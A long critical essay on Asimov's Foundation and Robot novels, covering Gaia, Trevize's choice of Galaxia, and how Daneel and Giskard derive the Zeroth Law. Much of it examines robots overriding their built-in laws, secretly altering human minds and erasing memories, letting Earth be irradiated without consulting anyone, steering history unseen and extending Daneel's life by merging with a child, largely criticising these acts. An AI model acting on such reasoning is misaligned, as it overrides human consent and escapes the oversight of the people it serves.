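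Gendibal saves himself with Sura Novi, a woman from the Hamish, Trantor's farming people. Her mind is so uncluttered that he can use it to tell whether any mentalic has been at work nearby. He shows the Speakers a tiny change in it, far too delicate to have been made by them or any other mentalic they know of. This is stronger evidence than the flattened brain waves in Darell's records, which the Mule might have caused.

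The Speakers eventually agree to send Gendibal by ship to track Trevize and learn what the Anti-Mules want. Novi goes with him, and neither of them knows yet that she is an agent of the Anti-Mules. Darell's group had similarly relied on Pelleas Anthor, who brought them their best evidence while working for the people they hoped to find. In both novels the hunters are right that someone is manipulating minds, and they get the proof through their opponents.

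Asimov has the Speakers object to hidden guidance, the same reaction they have spent five centuries trying to avoid in others. According to *Forward and Backward with the Foundation*, a critical essay on the seven novels, they dislike the idea that they are building a united galaxy for someone else to take over. They never ask how they must look to the people they guide. Gendibal's best reason for treating the Anti-Mules as enemies is a vague belief that they will step in as the real rulers when the Second Empire arrives. Wimmer and Wilkins marvel at his nerve, since the Second Foundation plans to do the same.

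They go further and argue that Gendibal, Branno and Trevize should not have interfered at all, because the Plan is working, hardly anyone else is unhappy, and the Anti-Mules have shown no sign of malice. In their view, the seemingly principled objection to hidden rule is mostly the ambition of people who want to rule instead. That fits Branno and Gendibal well, but it is less fair to Trevize, who expects to be dead long before the Second Empire exists. The absence of malice is also weak evidence that the Anti-Mules are harmless, since a group that intends to take power only at the end of the Plan would have every reason to behave well until then.

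### What Gaia is

Trevize and Pelorat can't find Earth in the galaxy's tables of planets, but Pelorat has heard of a world called Gaia, a name that meant Earth in some ancient language. In the Sayshell region, a scholar reluctantly tells them where Gaia is. It turns out to be the home of the Anti-Mules, not Earth.

Everything on Gaia belongs to one consciousness, including the animals, the rocks and the walls of the buildings. The visitors learn about it from a young woman named Blissenobiarella, or Bliss, with whom Pelorat slowly falls in love. Bliss is aware of herself as a separate person and mostly acts as one, but she is also part of the planet's larger mind.

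The Gaians share a conscience too, which is what matters most to Wimmer and Wilkins. None of them can mistreat another without painful consequences. Most societies depend on laws, officials and fear of punishment to protect people from each other, and Gaians carry that protection inside them. Asimov connects it with the Three Laws of Robotics and makes robots the model for how Gaians behave. (He saves Daneel's part in this for the next novel.)

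He is less clear about what Gaians give up. They keep individual awareness, but it is hard to see how a Gaian could plan anything the rest of Gaia found abhorrent, or hold out for long against a view everyone else shared. Wimmer and Wilkins see another loss in Gaia's preference for contentment over curiosity, which is strange in a book by Asimov, whose heroes nearly always win by finding something out. Wilkins thinks Trevize is right to choose it but shares his misgivings about the death of individuality.

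The Gaians hope to extend their shared mind to the whole galaxy, which would then become Galaxia.

### Why Gaia asks an outsider

Gendibal learns from Compor where Trevize has gone. As he approaches Gaia, he meets Branno in a First Foundation warship. Her shield, developed from Mental Static, holds off his mental powers, and neither can overcome the other. Novi reveals that she is an agent of Gaia and joins the struggle, leaving all three sides deadlocked. Bliss tells Trevize that Gaia arranged the deadlock. He can use his ship's computer to decide which side wins.

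Gaia is strong enough to impose its own choice on humanity, but its code of ethics forbids this. It therefore wants a non-Gaian to decide, and it picks Trevize because he has an almost unerring instinct for the right answer when he has too little information to work it out. Nobody has tampered with his mind, so the instinct is intact.

Gaia's scruple covers less than it seems to. TV Tropes, a wiki written by fans, traces the steps by which Gaia got its judge: it manipulated the Second Foundation, which manipulated the First, which sent Trevize away in a specially built ship. So Gaia chose the man, brought him to the place, set the moment and drew up the list of options. It left only his answer free. That is a real restraint, since he could have chosen against Gaia. But a court in which one of the parties appoints the judge has a problem even if nobody bribes him. (The novelist David Brin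 later claimed that someone had groomed Trevize for the part.)

Gaia's restraint also applies only to Trevize. Gaia believes it would be wrong to force humanity into Galaxia, yet it lets a single politician from Terminus agree on everyone's behalf. Trevize has no authority to speak for the rest of the galaxy, so Gaia is relying on his being right rather than on people's consent. The Second Foundation justified its own rule in much the same way, by pointing to knowledge that other people lacked.

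### The three offers

The sides offer Trevize three kinds of future:

| Victor | Speaking for it | What would follow | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Foundation | Branno | A Second Empire at once, ruled from Terminus | It would repeat the first Empire |
| Second Foundation | Gendibal | The Plan completed, with psychologists as rulers | Constant calculation would leave society at a dead end |
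| Gaia | Novi | One consciousness for the whole galaxy | People might lose their individuality |

Trevize rejects the First Foundation because choosing it would give him "the first Empire reborn", and the first Empire fell. Branno would also build the new one by force, five centuries before the galaxy is due to be ready under the Plan. Trevize knows her methods because she recently imprisoned him without regard for the constitution, threatened to kill him and sent him out as bait. He had earlier wanted the First Foundation to finish the Empire alone and serve as its own elite, but he turns this down now that he has the power to make it happen.

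The Second Foundation's offer is gentler. Shandess imagines an Empire in which most people are reasonably happy and the First Foundation keeps a fair amount of control, within limits. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* quotes the novel's objection that this would be a "perpetual living death by calculation". The psychologists would have to measure and correct everyone forever. The essay also argues that psychologists who train from an early age to differ from ordinary people in character, values and powers can't be sympathetic rulers, however kind they intend to be. The Speakers' squabbling makes them even harder to trust as rulers.

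Wimmer and Wilkins think Asimov strengthens the case against both Foundations by alluding to his earlier novels. Compor retells the plot of *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), in which the first Empire is a rigid dictatorship that can't understand its provinces. A Gaian elder named Dom tells a garbled version of *The End of Eternity*, a 1950s novel about an organisation that secretly alters history to make people as happy as possible. Its members are as petty as anyone else, and their kindness holds humanity back. Wimmer and Wilkins think they resemble the Second Foundation, partly because both groups call their students "Cubs" and have a grade of "Observer".

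The first comparison is convincing, because the First Foundation wants to restore an empire. The second depends heavily on two shared job titles, though the two organisations have the same faults. Wimmer and Wilkins also notice that the comparison isn't even-handed. Asimov links each Foundation to a story in which its kind of rule fails, but he links Gaia to robots in general and leaves readers to decide whether robots were good for humanity. He had written at least one story that would have counted against Gaia, "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), in which two robots conclude that they deserve to be called human more than people do.

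### Could anyone reverse the choice?

Trevize chooses Gaia on a feeling he can't explain. Afterwards he says he chose it because it was the only one of the three choices he could take back. Galaxia will take so long to form that there will still be time to stop it if he turns out to be wrong.

This is a sensible rule for deciding under ignorance. A doctor who can't yet tell which of two illnesses a patient has may begin with the treatment she can stop, even if she thinks the other is slightly more likely to work, because this gives her time to run more tests. Trevize can't check his intuition before he uses it, so he picks the option that lets him check it later. During their travels, he and Pelorat found that someone had removed every reference to Earth from the great library on Trantor, and Gaia denies responsibility. Trevize announces that he will look for Earth, because he can't be certain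 he chose correctly until he knows who hid it and why. He accepts Daneel's work only after that search, in the next novel.

The argument works less well as a comparison of the three futures, because Trevize compares Galaxia at its beginning with the empires after they have won. A victory for Branno would do some irreversible damage, since she means to destroy both the Second Foundation and Gaia, but her empire would not be permanent. The first Empire had enemies and rebels, and it eventually fell. A completed Galaxia would have nobody outside it to rebel, and the people within it would share a conscience that approved of it. Galaxia is the easiest of the three futures to stop in its first years, but probably the hardest to stop once it is finished.

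Galaxia's slowness helps only if somebody is watching and has the power to act. After Trevize decides, Gaia alters the minds of Branno and Gendibal so that each goes home believing in a minor victory and that Gaia doesn't exist. They lead or speak for the only two powers that might have opposed Galaxia, but they no longer know there is anything to oppose, and the rest of humanity never knew.

That leaves Trevize, Pelorat and Gaia. Trevize has one ship and no army, so he could reverse his choice only by persuading Gaia to give up its plan. Gaia might well listen, since it went to great trouble to get his judgement, but he could not compel it to agree. If Galaxia takes longer to form than he has left to live, the decision will eventually rest with Gaia alone. Each new world that joins would also add people who share Gaia's outlook.

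A person who cared above all about keeping humanity's options open might have preferred that nobody win. All three powers would then have survived, and people could have learned about Gaia and debated it. Gaia didn't offer Trevize that option. He could have objected, but by then the three powers were deadlocked and waiting for him to decide.

The altered memories are also hard to reconcile with Gaia's ethics. Gaia could say that it did Branno and Gendibal no harm, that it prevented a war, and that a galaxy in a panic about Gaia would be no freer to choose wisely. These are respectable reasons, and Preem Palver could have given similar ones for the staged defeat 120 years earlier, when the First Foundation went home sure that it had won. But Palver's psychologists were hiding only themselves, while Gaia also hides the decision, so the losers can't appeal against it or even regret it.

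### Two judgements of the ending

*Foundation's Edge* won the Hugo Award for best novel in 1983 and was Asimov's first book to reach the *New York Times* best-seller list. But the British critic David Langford, reviewing it for the magazine *White Dwarf* in March 1983, complained of endless pages of grey dialogue and said that it weakened the trilogy. For three books, readers had followed people struggling towards a peaceful Second Empire. In Langford's view, Asimov now rejected that goal, presumably because it had begun to look fascist, and turned the trilogy into "pointless chronicles of misguided effort".

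Langford was more sympathetic in a later piece on his website, Ansible. He called Gaia "a sort of Third Foundation" and guessed that Asimov, a political liberal, had long been uneasy about a utopia ruled by a few born leaders who could control minds. If so, Asimov had come to share something like the objection Charles Elkins made in 1976, that the trilogy's happy ending put experts in charge of everyone.

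Langford is right that the sequel changes what the trilogy was for, and readers who hoped to see the Second Empire never will. But "pointless" goes too far. Hardin still saved Terminus from its neighbours, and the Second Foundation still stopped the Mule, whatever became of the Plan. People in the trilogy had also been wrong before about what they were working for. The first settlers spent fifty years on an encyclopedia that Seldon never cared about. In *Foundation's Edge*, the Second Foundation's psychologists are wrong too, though they had thought they knew what everyone was working for.

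Zachary Reger's *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon* (2025) makes the choice of Galaxia look less like a reversal. Asimov believed for most of his life that humanity needed to unite to survive. In a 1987 editorial he wrote that somebody was bound to govern him, and that he would rather it were a distant bureaucrat than the neighbourhood bully. His fiction also moves towards unity, from nations to a world government and then to a galactic empire, and Reger places Galaxia at the end of this progression. Trevize rejects the two Foundations because both are forms of enlightened despotism, one military and one psychic. Galaxia gives him the unity of an empire without an emperor, since the people who make it up also govern it.

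Reger supports this with Plato's comparison of a well-run city to a healthy soul. A soul in conflict with itself makes a person irrational, and a city is divided in the same way when its members pursue separate aims. Plato's remedy was to put reason in charge of appetite and philosophers in charge of the city. Reger observes that the trilogy follows Plato's division of society quite closely, with the Second Foundation as the ruling class, the First as the soldiers and everyone else as the traders. Galaxia has no such classes, but its members still share a common purpose.

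This is the best account of why Galaxia might appeal to someone who, like Trevize, hates the idea of a hidden elite. If everybody shares in the mind that decides, there is no separate elite. Plato only partly supports this view, because he thought that both a soul and a city need a ruling part. Reger has to adopt Plato's idea of unity without the rulers, and he doesn't explain how a mind made of quadrillions of people would settle a disagreement.

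His reading also describes Galaxia once it exists. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* makes a distinction that matters more for everyone alive in the year 498, between the Gaians, who have a say in how Gaia runs, and the rest of the galaxy, which has none even though Gaia is deciding its future. Trevize thinks Galaxia is the best future for humanity but doesn't want to be part of it, a position the essay calls "weaselly".

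## How and why did Daneel steer humanity for twenty thousand years?

Daneel wanted Galaxia long before Trevize chose it. He had encouraged the creation of Gaia as one of several attempts to obey the Zeroth Law, which he and his friend Giskard had worked out themselves. Asimov tells how they did this in *Robots and Empire* (1985), set nearly twenty thousand years before Trevize's journey. He explained in his memoir that he thought of Daneel as the real hero of the robot books and wanted to make him the main character. He also wanted to connect those books with the later history. His friends Lester and Judy-Lynn del Rey, the editors of Del Rey Books, advised against this, but his editors at Doubleday encouraged it.

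### Two robots and a plot against Earth

When the novel opens, Elijah Baley, the detective who worked with Daneel, has been dead for almost two centuries. The Spacers, who live on the fifty oldest colonies and rely on robots for everything, look down on the people of Earth and for a long time kept them from leaving. But since Baley's day, emigrants from Earth have settled new planets without robots. These Settlers revere Earth as their mother world.

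Gladia Delmarre, a Spacer who once loved Baley, has inherited Daneel and Giskard from the scientist Han Fastolfe. Only Daneel knows that Giskard can sense and adjust minds. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, Giskard had long used this power to promote emigration from Earth, because meeting Baley convinced him that Fastolfe was right to favour it. On a visit to Earth, he also reprogrammed some of the planet's robots to make officials friendlier to colonisation. So Giskard was steering human history before either robot had thought of the Zeroth Law. The First Law allowed this as long as he believed that each small intervention hurt nobody.

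Two Spacers, Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, now plan to destroy Earth with a "nuclear intensifier", a device that speeds up natural radioactive decay in the planet's crust. The robots discover the plan, but the First Law stops them from attacking the plotters. Read strictly, the law makes a robot protect the person in front of it even if everyone else is in danger. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a study of the stories for computer engineers, quotes a robot who senses "the oncoming of catastrophe" and can do nothing except follow the Laws.

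### How they reached the Zeroth Law

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds a similar idea in Asimov's earlier story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where huge stationary machines run the world's economy and do very slight harm to a few people for the general good. They also make mistakes on purpose, so that people will think they still have a part to play. In a later story the machines decide that people are better off running their own affairs and phase themselves out. The machines treated humanity's good as part of the First Law, whereas Daneel and Giskard come to believe they need a separate law. The two robots reach it slowly because their brains resist the thought.

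Several Settler ships have been destroyed on Solaria, a Spacer world that its human inhabitants seem to have abandoned. The robots left there attack visitors because their makers taught them to count only people with a Solarian accent as human. They can therefore kill almost anyone without breaking the First Law. Daneel and Giskard realise that the meaning of the Laws depends on how a robot's designers define the words in them.

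Daneel then starts to ask whether robots might change the Laws too, if humans can. He gets as far as "we ourselves might mod-" and stops, because finishing the sentence could cause roblock, Asimov's term for the paralysis that sets in when a robot's Laws conflict with equal force. Giskard warns him to go no further.

Baley had supplied another part of the answer on his deathbed, when he asked to see Daneel and told him that one life is a single thread in the tapestry of humanity, and that Daneel should keep his mind on the tapestry. Baley meant to comfort Daneel, for whom any human death is painful, and sent him away before the end to spare him the sight. Two centuries later, Daneel reasons that if humanity as a whole matters more than any one person, a law that protects humanity must rank above the law that protects individuals.

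Daneel acts on this before he can fully justify it. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* points to a scene in which he saves Giskard instead of a human being, although under the original Laws he should have saved the human. He could defend the choice only by arguing that humanity needed a mentalic robot more than it needed that person.

Clarke notices that Asimov uses "humanity" in two senses. It can mean all individual people, or something separate from them, as "the State" is separate from its citizens, and Baley's tapestry suggests both. In the first sense, the argument seems like simple arithmetic. Asimov's robots had often weighed one life against several, and a robot who may hurt one person to save two can surely hurt one to save everybody.

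In the first sense, the Zeroth Law only extends the First Law to a very large number of people, so a robot obeying it would still have to add up what happened to each of them. In the second sense, the pattern could survive, or even improve, while any number of people died. Daneel begins with the first sense, which is easy to accept, but the robots' first major decision under the new law depends on the second.

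### Why Giskard could not accept it

Daneel states the law to Vasilia Aliena, a roboticist and Fastolfe's estranged daughter, who has guessed that Giskard can alter minds. She answers at once that humanity is an abstraction. She says a robot can point to a person, see an injury and understand it, and asks whether it could ever point to humanity. Giskard then makes her forget what she knows about his powers.

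Giskard shares her doubt, although he comes to believe in the law. He tells Daneel that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties" while the Zeroth Law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke thinks Asimov exaggerates the contrast, since robots have to estimate probabilities even when they protect one person. In Asimov's first robot story, a robot named Robbie has to judge that a tractor will hit a little girl before he snatches her out of its path, which knocks the breath out of her. Still, Robbie can see the child, the tractor and the result within a few seconds. A robot deciding whether humanity should have one government or many might not know the result even after ten thousand years.

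Daneel eventually offers an answer based on mentalic power. A mind that can sense the "hum" of thought from all the people on Earth could imagine a similar hum from the whole galaxy and point to that as humanity. This meets Vasilia's challenge as she worded it, but it doesn't solve Giskard's problem. A robot could tell from the hum that humanity exists, and perhaps that it is angry, but not whether a new law would make people's grandchildren better off.

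Inaba (2023), in *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, stresses that humans built the Three Laws into robots, whereas two robots arrived at the Zeroth Law by talking to each other. Each time they apply it, these robots must judge for themselves what humanity is and what would be good for it.

### The decision to let Earth die

The robots catch up with Amadiro and Mandamus at Three Mile Island, the site of an old nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Amadiro wants Earth to become uninhabitable within a few years. Giskard uses the Zeroth Law to override the First Law and alters Amadiro's brain to stop him, which puts his own brain under dangerous strain.

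Mandamus then claims that he had always meant to spread the disaster over many decades. Giskard could stop him as well, but instead lets him start the intensifier and then removes Mandamus's memory of having done it. TV Tropes' *Robots and Empire* page gives the intensifier's setting as 150 years. Giskard has concluded that people must leave Earth for good. If they do, he expects them to recover their energy, fill the galaxy and in time form a Galactic Empire.

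Some of the harm was certain. Earth was home to far more people than all the Spacer worlds together, and they or their descendants would have to leave or live with rising radiation. Those who stayed would end up in the few uncontaminated areas, as in *Pebble in the Sky*. Humanity would also lose the planet where it began, and by Trevize's time nothing can live there.

Giskard could only guess at the benefit of letting radiation poison Earth, because he had no psychohistory, only the idea that such a science might exist. People were already leaving Earth, so the benefit was limited to whatever extra settlement the radiation caused. He feared that the Settlers' attachment to Earth would hold them back, but it might have faded anyway as their own planets grew. The Empire's later success shows that his prediction came true, but not that poisoning Earth was necessary.

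Giskard consulted none of the people who would be affected. The only human in the discussion was Mandamus, an enemy of Earth, and Giskard erased his memory of it. A warning might have achieved much of what Giskard wanted, since 150 years is a long time to organise an evacuation. It would also have let people look for the intensifier and turn it off.

Most of those who gained from the decision were not yet born. If "humanity" means the people living on Earth that day, Giskard harmed it. He can claim to have protected it only if the word means something that continues through the generations and can benefit even when its present members lose. He acted on this second meaning, although he had never been able to point to humanity in that sense.

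The strain of harming people for an uncertain good destroys Giskard's brain. Before it fails, he tells Daneel which circuits to change to gain the same mentalic power, and Daneel changes them. Asimov implies that Daneel's long friendship with humans, above all with Baley, lets him adapt gradually to the Zeroth Law and survive it.

Asimov also had a practical reason for this ending. He had made Earth radioactive in *Pebble in the Sky*, apparently through a nuclear war, and critics pointed out that a war bad enough to leave such radiation for centuries would have killed everything at once. The intensifier gave him a slower cause. He knew that Earth had to become radioactive before he invented Giskard's reasons for allowing it, which may be why the case for letting Mandamus go ahead seems so thin.

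### From choosing to shaping

Before Giskard dies, the robots see that they need more than a better rule. Giskard says that once "humanity in the abstract" enters the Laws of Robotics, they begin to merge with the Laws of Humanics, which would describe how people behave, as the Laws of Robotics describe robots, but may not exist. Fastolfe had hoped to discover these laws and had studied his daughter Vasilia closely to do so. The robots also conclude that choosing between people is not enough and that "we must be able to shape". To obey the Zeroth Law, they would have to change human society until they could predict what would hurt it.

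Daneel spends the rest of his life steering humanity. The account below follows the order of the story, so Gaia comes before Seldon. According to TV Tropes, the planet was already hidden from the rest of the galaxy before Seldon was born.

| Instrument | What Daneel did | What it gave him | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactic Empire | Helped to set it up, with other robots working in secret | A single human society that could live without robot servants | It decayed and fell |
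| Alpha Centauri | Arranged for people from Earth to settle there | A refuge for the last of Earth's population | They had one island and killed strangers to keep it secret |
| Gaia | Encouraged its creation and hid it from the Empire | A working example of many minds as one being | It covered a single planet |
| High office | Served two emperors as first minister under the name Eto Demerzel | Direct influence over government | He could not stop the Empire's decline |
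| Psychohistory | Persuaded Seldon to turn the theory into a practical science | A way to calculate what would harm humanity | It failed against the Mule |
| Trevize | Arranged for him to choose humanity's future | A human decision | Everything depended on one man's intuition |

Robots had to disappear from view for the plan to work. The Spacers had become so used to their robots' protection that they gave up exploring, and the Settlers overtook them. Inaba describes the resulting dilemma. People decline if robots serve them openly, so a robot who wants to protect humanity should leave, but one who leaves altogether accepts the risk that humanity will destroy itself. Daneel therefore stays hidden, watches and steps in when he thinks he must. He also has to pass for human because people would not accept guidance from a machine.

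Daneel's recruitment of Seldon shows how he works with individuals. When Seldon, still a young mathematician, comes to Trantor, a journalist named Chetter Hummin warns him that Demerzel is after him. Hummin helps him escape, convinces him that the Empire is dying and urges him to make psychohistory usable. He also introduces him to Dors Venabili, who protects Seldon and later marries him. Hummin and Demerzel are both Daneel, and Dors is one of his robots. Daneel stages both the pursuit and the rescue so that Seldon will do work Daneel believes is necessary.

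Psychohistory resolves much of what had troubled Giskard by putting figures on the alternatives, as Seldon did for the dark age. A robot with such figures can compare two harms to humanity almost the way Robbie compared letting a tractor hit a child with knocking the breath out of her. But the figures cover how long the dark age lasts, so they can't be used to decide whether people are better off in a peaceful empire under hidden psychologists or in a rougher one they run themselves.

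Galaxia would remove the difficulty in another way. If all human minds became parts of one being, humanity would no longer be an abstraction, and a robot could point to it as easily as to a person. Galaxia would know when it was hurt and could say so. Protecting it under the Zeroth Law would be much like protecting a person under the First Law.

This solution is elegant, but it changes what the law protects. Daneel would make humanity easier to protect by turning quadrillions of separate people, whose good he couldn't measure, into a single being whose good he could. If the loss of separate lives is itself a harm, Galaxia breaks the law it was meant to satisfy, and no calculation can settle whether that loss is a harm.

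The whole system of guidance also depends on Daneel, who must finish the work before he wears out. His first brain lasted ten thousand years, but each replacement has been more complex and more fragile. The latest, which Wimmer and Wilkins count as his fifth in *Home again, home again, in so many ways*, is failing after only six hundred years, and no better one is possible. He intends to merge his mind with that of Fallom, a child from Solaria, so that he can live a few more centuries and see Galaxia completed.

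Solarians such as Fallom make humanity even harder to define. They have returned to their planet and altered their bodies to have both sexes and to power machines with their brains. They regard everyone else as half human. Bliss kills one of them to save her friends, which leads Wimmer to ask whether a person could change so much that a robot would feel free to kill him. Robots once attacked visitors to Solaria because of a narrow definition of "human". Twenty thousand years later, any robot that meets a Solarian has to decide whether the Solarian counts as human.

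### Why a human had to decide

Fandom's *Foundation and Earth* page describes Daneel as responsible for making Trevize choose, but not for the choice itself. The Laws make it almost impossible for Daneel to order Gaia to go ahead, even though he had spent thousands of years preparing for it.

The Zeroth Law forbids Daneel to merge all minds if doing so would harm humanity, but also forbids him to do nothing if humanity will come to harm without the merger. He can't establish which is true, so he faces the kind of conflict that causes roblock. He also saw Giskard die from settling a smaller question of this kind on his own judgement.

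In the robot stories, the most advanced robots avoid paralysis between two equal harms by picking one at random and sticking to it. That might do for a robot who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, but it would be a terrible way to decide the future of humanity. A human decision is better because the Second Law tells robots to obey people unless a higher law forbids it, so a human instruction can settle the choice when the higher law gives no clear answer. Trevize also has an instinct for the right answer, which Daneel lacks.

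This arrangement protects humanity from Daneel, but it equally protects him from Giskard's fate, because he doesn't have to be certain that Galaxia is good for people if a human he trusts has said so. Yet as Inaba points out, Trevize makes the decision Daneel was suggesting. Daneel therefore gets the outcome he hoped for, while a human takes responsibility for it.

### Does the law permit anything a robot can justify?

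Baley raises the main objection to the Zeroth Law in *The Caves of Steel*, some thirty years before Asimov wrote the law down. He jokes that the First Law really means a robot must not hurt anyone "unless he can think of a way to prove" that it is for the person's own good. The Zeroth Law makes such a proof much easier to find, because a robot can see whether a particular man is better off but can always say that the benefits to humanity will come later. David Langford, reviewing *Robots and Empire* in January 1987, thought the law amounted to "the end justifies the means" and was surprised that Asimov didn't seem even mildly worried.

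Clarke is more concerned with who applies the law. The robots adopt it because they think they can handle its difficulties better than anyone else, and they also decide what "humanity" means. He warns that they could come to count themselves as human, and eventually only themselves. The novels do not go that far, since Daneel and Giskard define human beings as all members of *Homo sapiens*, and Daneel works for them until the end. Clarke argues more convincingly that whoever is at the top of a hierarchy must be open to review by someone else, which Daneel is not, because no one knows he is there.

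Amazing Stories' *The Foundation Trilogy Reread* finds the hidden robots creepier than the Second Foundation, even though the robots are bound by their laws, and asks what human choice is worth if everything is decided in advance.

Asimov partly answers this criticism through Giskard's death, which Langford overlooks. It shows that a robot can't use the Zeroth Law as an excuse. Unlike a human politician, who can sacrifice a province for the greater good with a clear conscience, a robot who hurts people without being sure of the benefit may destroy himself. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 thesis on the robot novels, Chatterjee argues that suffering and empathy sustain a robot's sense of self in *Robots and Empire*. On that reading, the pain is part of what makes these robots trustworthy.

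Daneel's later conduct also counts in his favour. He gives up the office of first minister and offers it to Seldon, takes no public credit and leaves the largest decision to a human. TV Tropes describes his aim as preserving people's ability to define their own destiny while keeping them from destroying themselves. By contrast, the Mule used similar powers to conquer planets.

But Giskard's death is a poor safeguard. His brain failed only after he had let Mandamus start the machine, so his death saved nobody on Earth. The failure was also a response to doubt, so a robot who was mistaken about what humanity needed but completely sure of himself would feel no strain. Giskard and Daneel both worked out the Zeroth Law, but Giskard found it harder to believe. He died, and Daneel went on to guide humanity for twenty thousand years. In the later novels Asimov never gives Daneel another partner who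 argues with him as Giskard did.

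## What happens when someone finds Daneel out?

Asimov wrote three discoveries of Daneel. Trevize finds him on the Moon in a 1986 novel. The other two take place more than five centuries earlier, in prequels that Asimov wrote later.

| Novel | Published | Story date | Who finds out | How Daneel responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Foundation and Earth* | 1986 | Year 498 | Golan Trevize and his companions | Explains himself and asks for a child's brain |
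| *Prelude to Foundation* | 1988 | 50 years before Terminus | Hari Seldon | Admits it and asks for Seldon's help |
| *Forward the Foundation* | 1993 | About 40 years before Terminus | The politician Laskin Joranum, who tells the public | Makes the public laugh at the idea |

Someone who reads the books in story order learns of Seldon's agreement first and may take it as a precedent for Trevize's, but Trevize doesn't know that Seldon agreed.

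### Trevize's search for Earth

*Foundation and Earth* opens on Gaia with the words "Why did I do it?", quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's November 1986 review, *Asimov's galactic search for the planet Earth*. Trevize feels certain that he was right to choose Galaxia, but he can't say why, and he hates the thought of people losing their individuality. TV Tropes cites his description of himself as a "black box", a device whose users care only about its output.

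Trevize believes he will find the reason on Earth. This is another intuition, though the missing records suggest that Earth matters to somebody. *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* points out that removing every mention of the planet would mean checking every book, film and trivia game on 25 million worlds. It asks why the robots didn't instead post Gaian guards outside the solar system to turn back the few people who came looking. Erasing the records also drew attention to the secret. If the library on Trantor had kept an ordinary entry describing Earth as radioactive and empty, Trevize would have had less reason to go.

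Trevize travels with Pelorat and Bliss. Gaia sends Bliss to protect him because his judgement is valuable, and he regards her as a spy. He and Bliss argue about Galaxia for much of the voyage, and she uses the worlds they visit to support her case. On Aurora, the first planet the Spacers settled, packs of wild dogs have taken over. Melpomenia has lost nearly all its air. The 1,200 people of Solaria live alone on vast estates, and one of them, Sarton Bander, tries to kill the visitors. On Alpha, friendly islanders infect Trevize with a virus so that he can't reveal where they live. Bliss concludes that isolated worlds decay, and she compares Solaria to a cancer.

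Her examples come from an unusual group of planets, because the travellers are following a trail of forgotten colonies that isolation has already ruined. Millions of other worlds trade and quarrel with each other and manage without a shared mind.

On Melpomenia they find a wall inscribed with the coordinates of all fifty Spacer worlds. Pelorat reasons that the first colonists would have spread from Earth in every direction, so their planets should form a rough sphere with Earth near the middle. The ship's computer corrects the positions for twenty thousand years of stellar motion, and the centre falls close to Alpha, a double star. Earth's sun is single, so Trevize tries a bright star nearby that is missing from the galactic map.

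It is the right star, but nothing can live on Earth. The travellers have brought Fallom, Bander's fourteen-year-old child, whom Bliss rescued after accidentally killing Bander. Fallom sneaks to the computer and focuses it on the Moon, and Trevize realises that someone could be living under the surface. As they descend, Bliss senses a powerful mind that is neither fully human nor fully robotic. Daneel lets them in, and their ship is drawn into an underground hall where he is waiting.

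### What Daneel admits

Daneel tells them who he is and takes responsibility for the settlement on Alpha, Gaia, psychohistory and the missing records. He had turned to psychohistory as a fallback when he thought he might never get Gaia to work. The First Foundation fought its wars for this fallback, and fifty psychologists gave up their lives or freedom for it. By this point, according to the essay, the Seldon Plan has become little more than the First Foundation's superstition.

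Daneel also explains why Gaia's people behave so well. A shared mind could not form unless its members valued the whole above themselves, so he gave the Gaians, who are human, an equivalent of the Laws of Robotics. Their enthusiasm for Galaxia is therefore poor evidence that other people would be happy in it.

Daneel says Trevize's decision was the only thing he left free. Trevize cannot check this, because a mentalic as skilled as Daneel could have altered Trevize's mind without leaving a trace. The best reason to believe Daneel is that he needed a human to decide, and an answer he had planted in Trevize's mind would have been his own judgement.

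Daneel then asks for Fallom, so that he can merge his failing brain with hers. He rules out Trevize's brain because he considers Trevize too valuable as an independent judge. Fallom is used to robots and can expect to live for centuries. She also has transducer-lobes, organs in the brain that let Solarians turn heat into usable power.

### How the travellers respond

Pelorat has spent his career collecting legends about Earth, and now he can question someone who was there, though according to Amazing Stories there is no sign that the travellers will ever share their discoveries with a wider audience. When Daneel explains why robots find humanity so hard to protect, Pelorat realises before Daneel tells him that Galaxia would solve the problem, and he seems more excited than alarmed.

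Bliss suffers most from losing Fallom, whom she saved from the Solarian robots over Trevize's objections and has cared for ever since. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Bliss is grief-stricken but recognises that she has no choice. Her consent means less than it seems to, because Daneel shaped the conscience that leads her to give Fallom up.

Fallom runs to Daneel shouting "Jemby!", the name of the robot that looked after her on Solaria. She goes with him willingly, but she is a child who has lost her parent and her home, and she thinks he is Jemby. Asimov doesn't explain how much of her would survive the merger. Daneel could hardly justify the merger under the original Three Laws, which put a robot's survival below the safety of any human being. He needs the Zeroth Law for this, as Giskard did when he let Earth become radioactive. Like Giskard, he can't point to the humanity he hopes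 to benefit, though he knows which girl will be harmed.

Trevize questions Daneel closely, then accepts his work and doesn't prevent the merger. Many readers have a reason to trust Daneel that Trevize lacks, since they remember him as Elijah Baley's partner. Wilkins admits that the scene brings a tear to his eye, especially when Daneel talks about Baley, but has no idea what a casual reader would make of it. Trevize, who has known Daneel for less than a day, accepts him because he has finally worked out a reason for Galaxia.

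### The argument from other galaxies

Trevize's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Psychohistory has two stated axioms. The population must be very large, and it must not know the predictions.
2. Both depend on an axiom so basic that nobody mentioned it, "that there is only one species of intelligence in the Galaxy".
3. This may be true of our galaxy, but there are others, and intelligent species may have developed there.
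4. A species that has taken over its own galaxy may go on to invade others.
5. Seldon's mathematics would not describe the invaders' behaviour, so his Plan would be useless against them.
6. Invaders could turn divided humans against each other, but they could not divide Galaxia. Only Galaxia could resist them.

The first two steps are sound. The Mule wrecked the Plan even though he was only a human mutant. The unstated axiom has already failed without any invaders, because Daneel is an intelligent being who isn't human, and he has been changing history for twenty thousand years. Wimmer and Wilkins make a similar point about robots, Gaia and the Solarians.

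The last step is much weaker. If psychohistory can't cope with aliens, that is a reason not to rely on the Second Foundation. It is a weaker objection to Branno's empire, which would fight with warships and doesn't need psychohistory. Humans could also unite for defence without merging their minds, as allied countries do. Trevize could answer that alliances break under pressure, and that an enemy with the Mule's powers would break them easily. But such an enemy might find Galaxia easier to take over, because anyone who gained control of part of it would already be in contact with the rest, whereas the Mule had to reach his victims separately.

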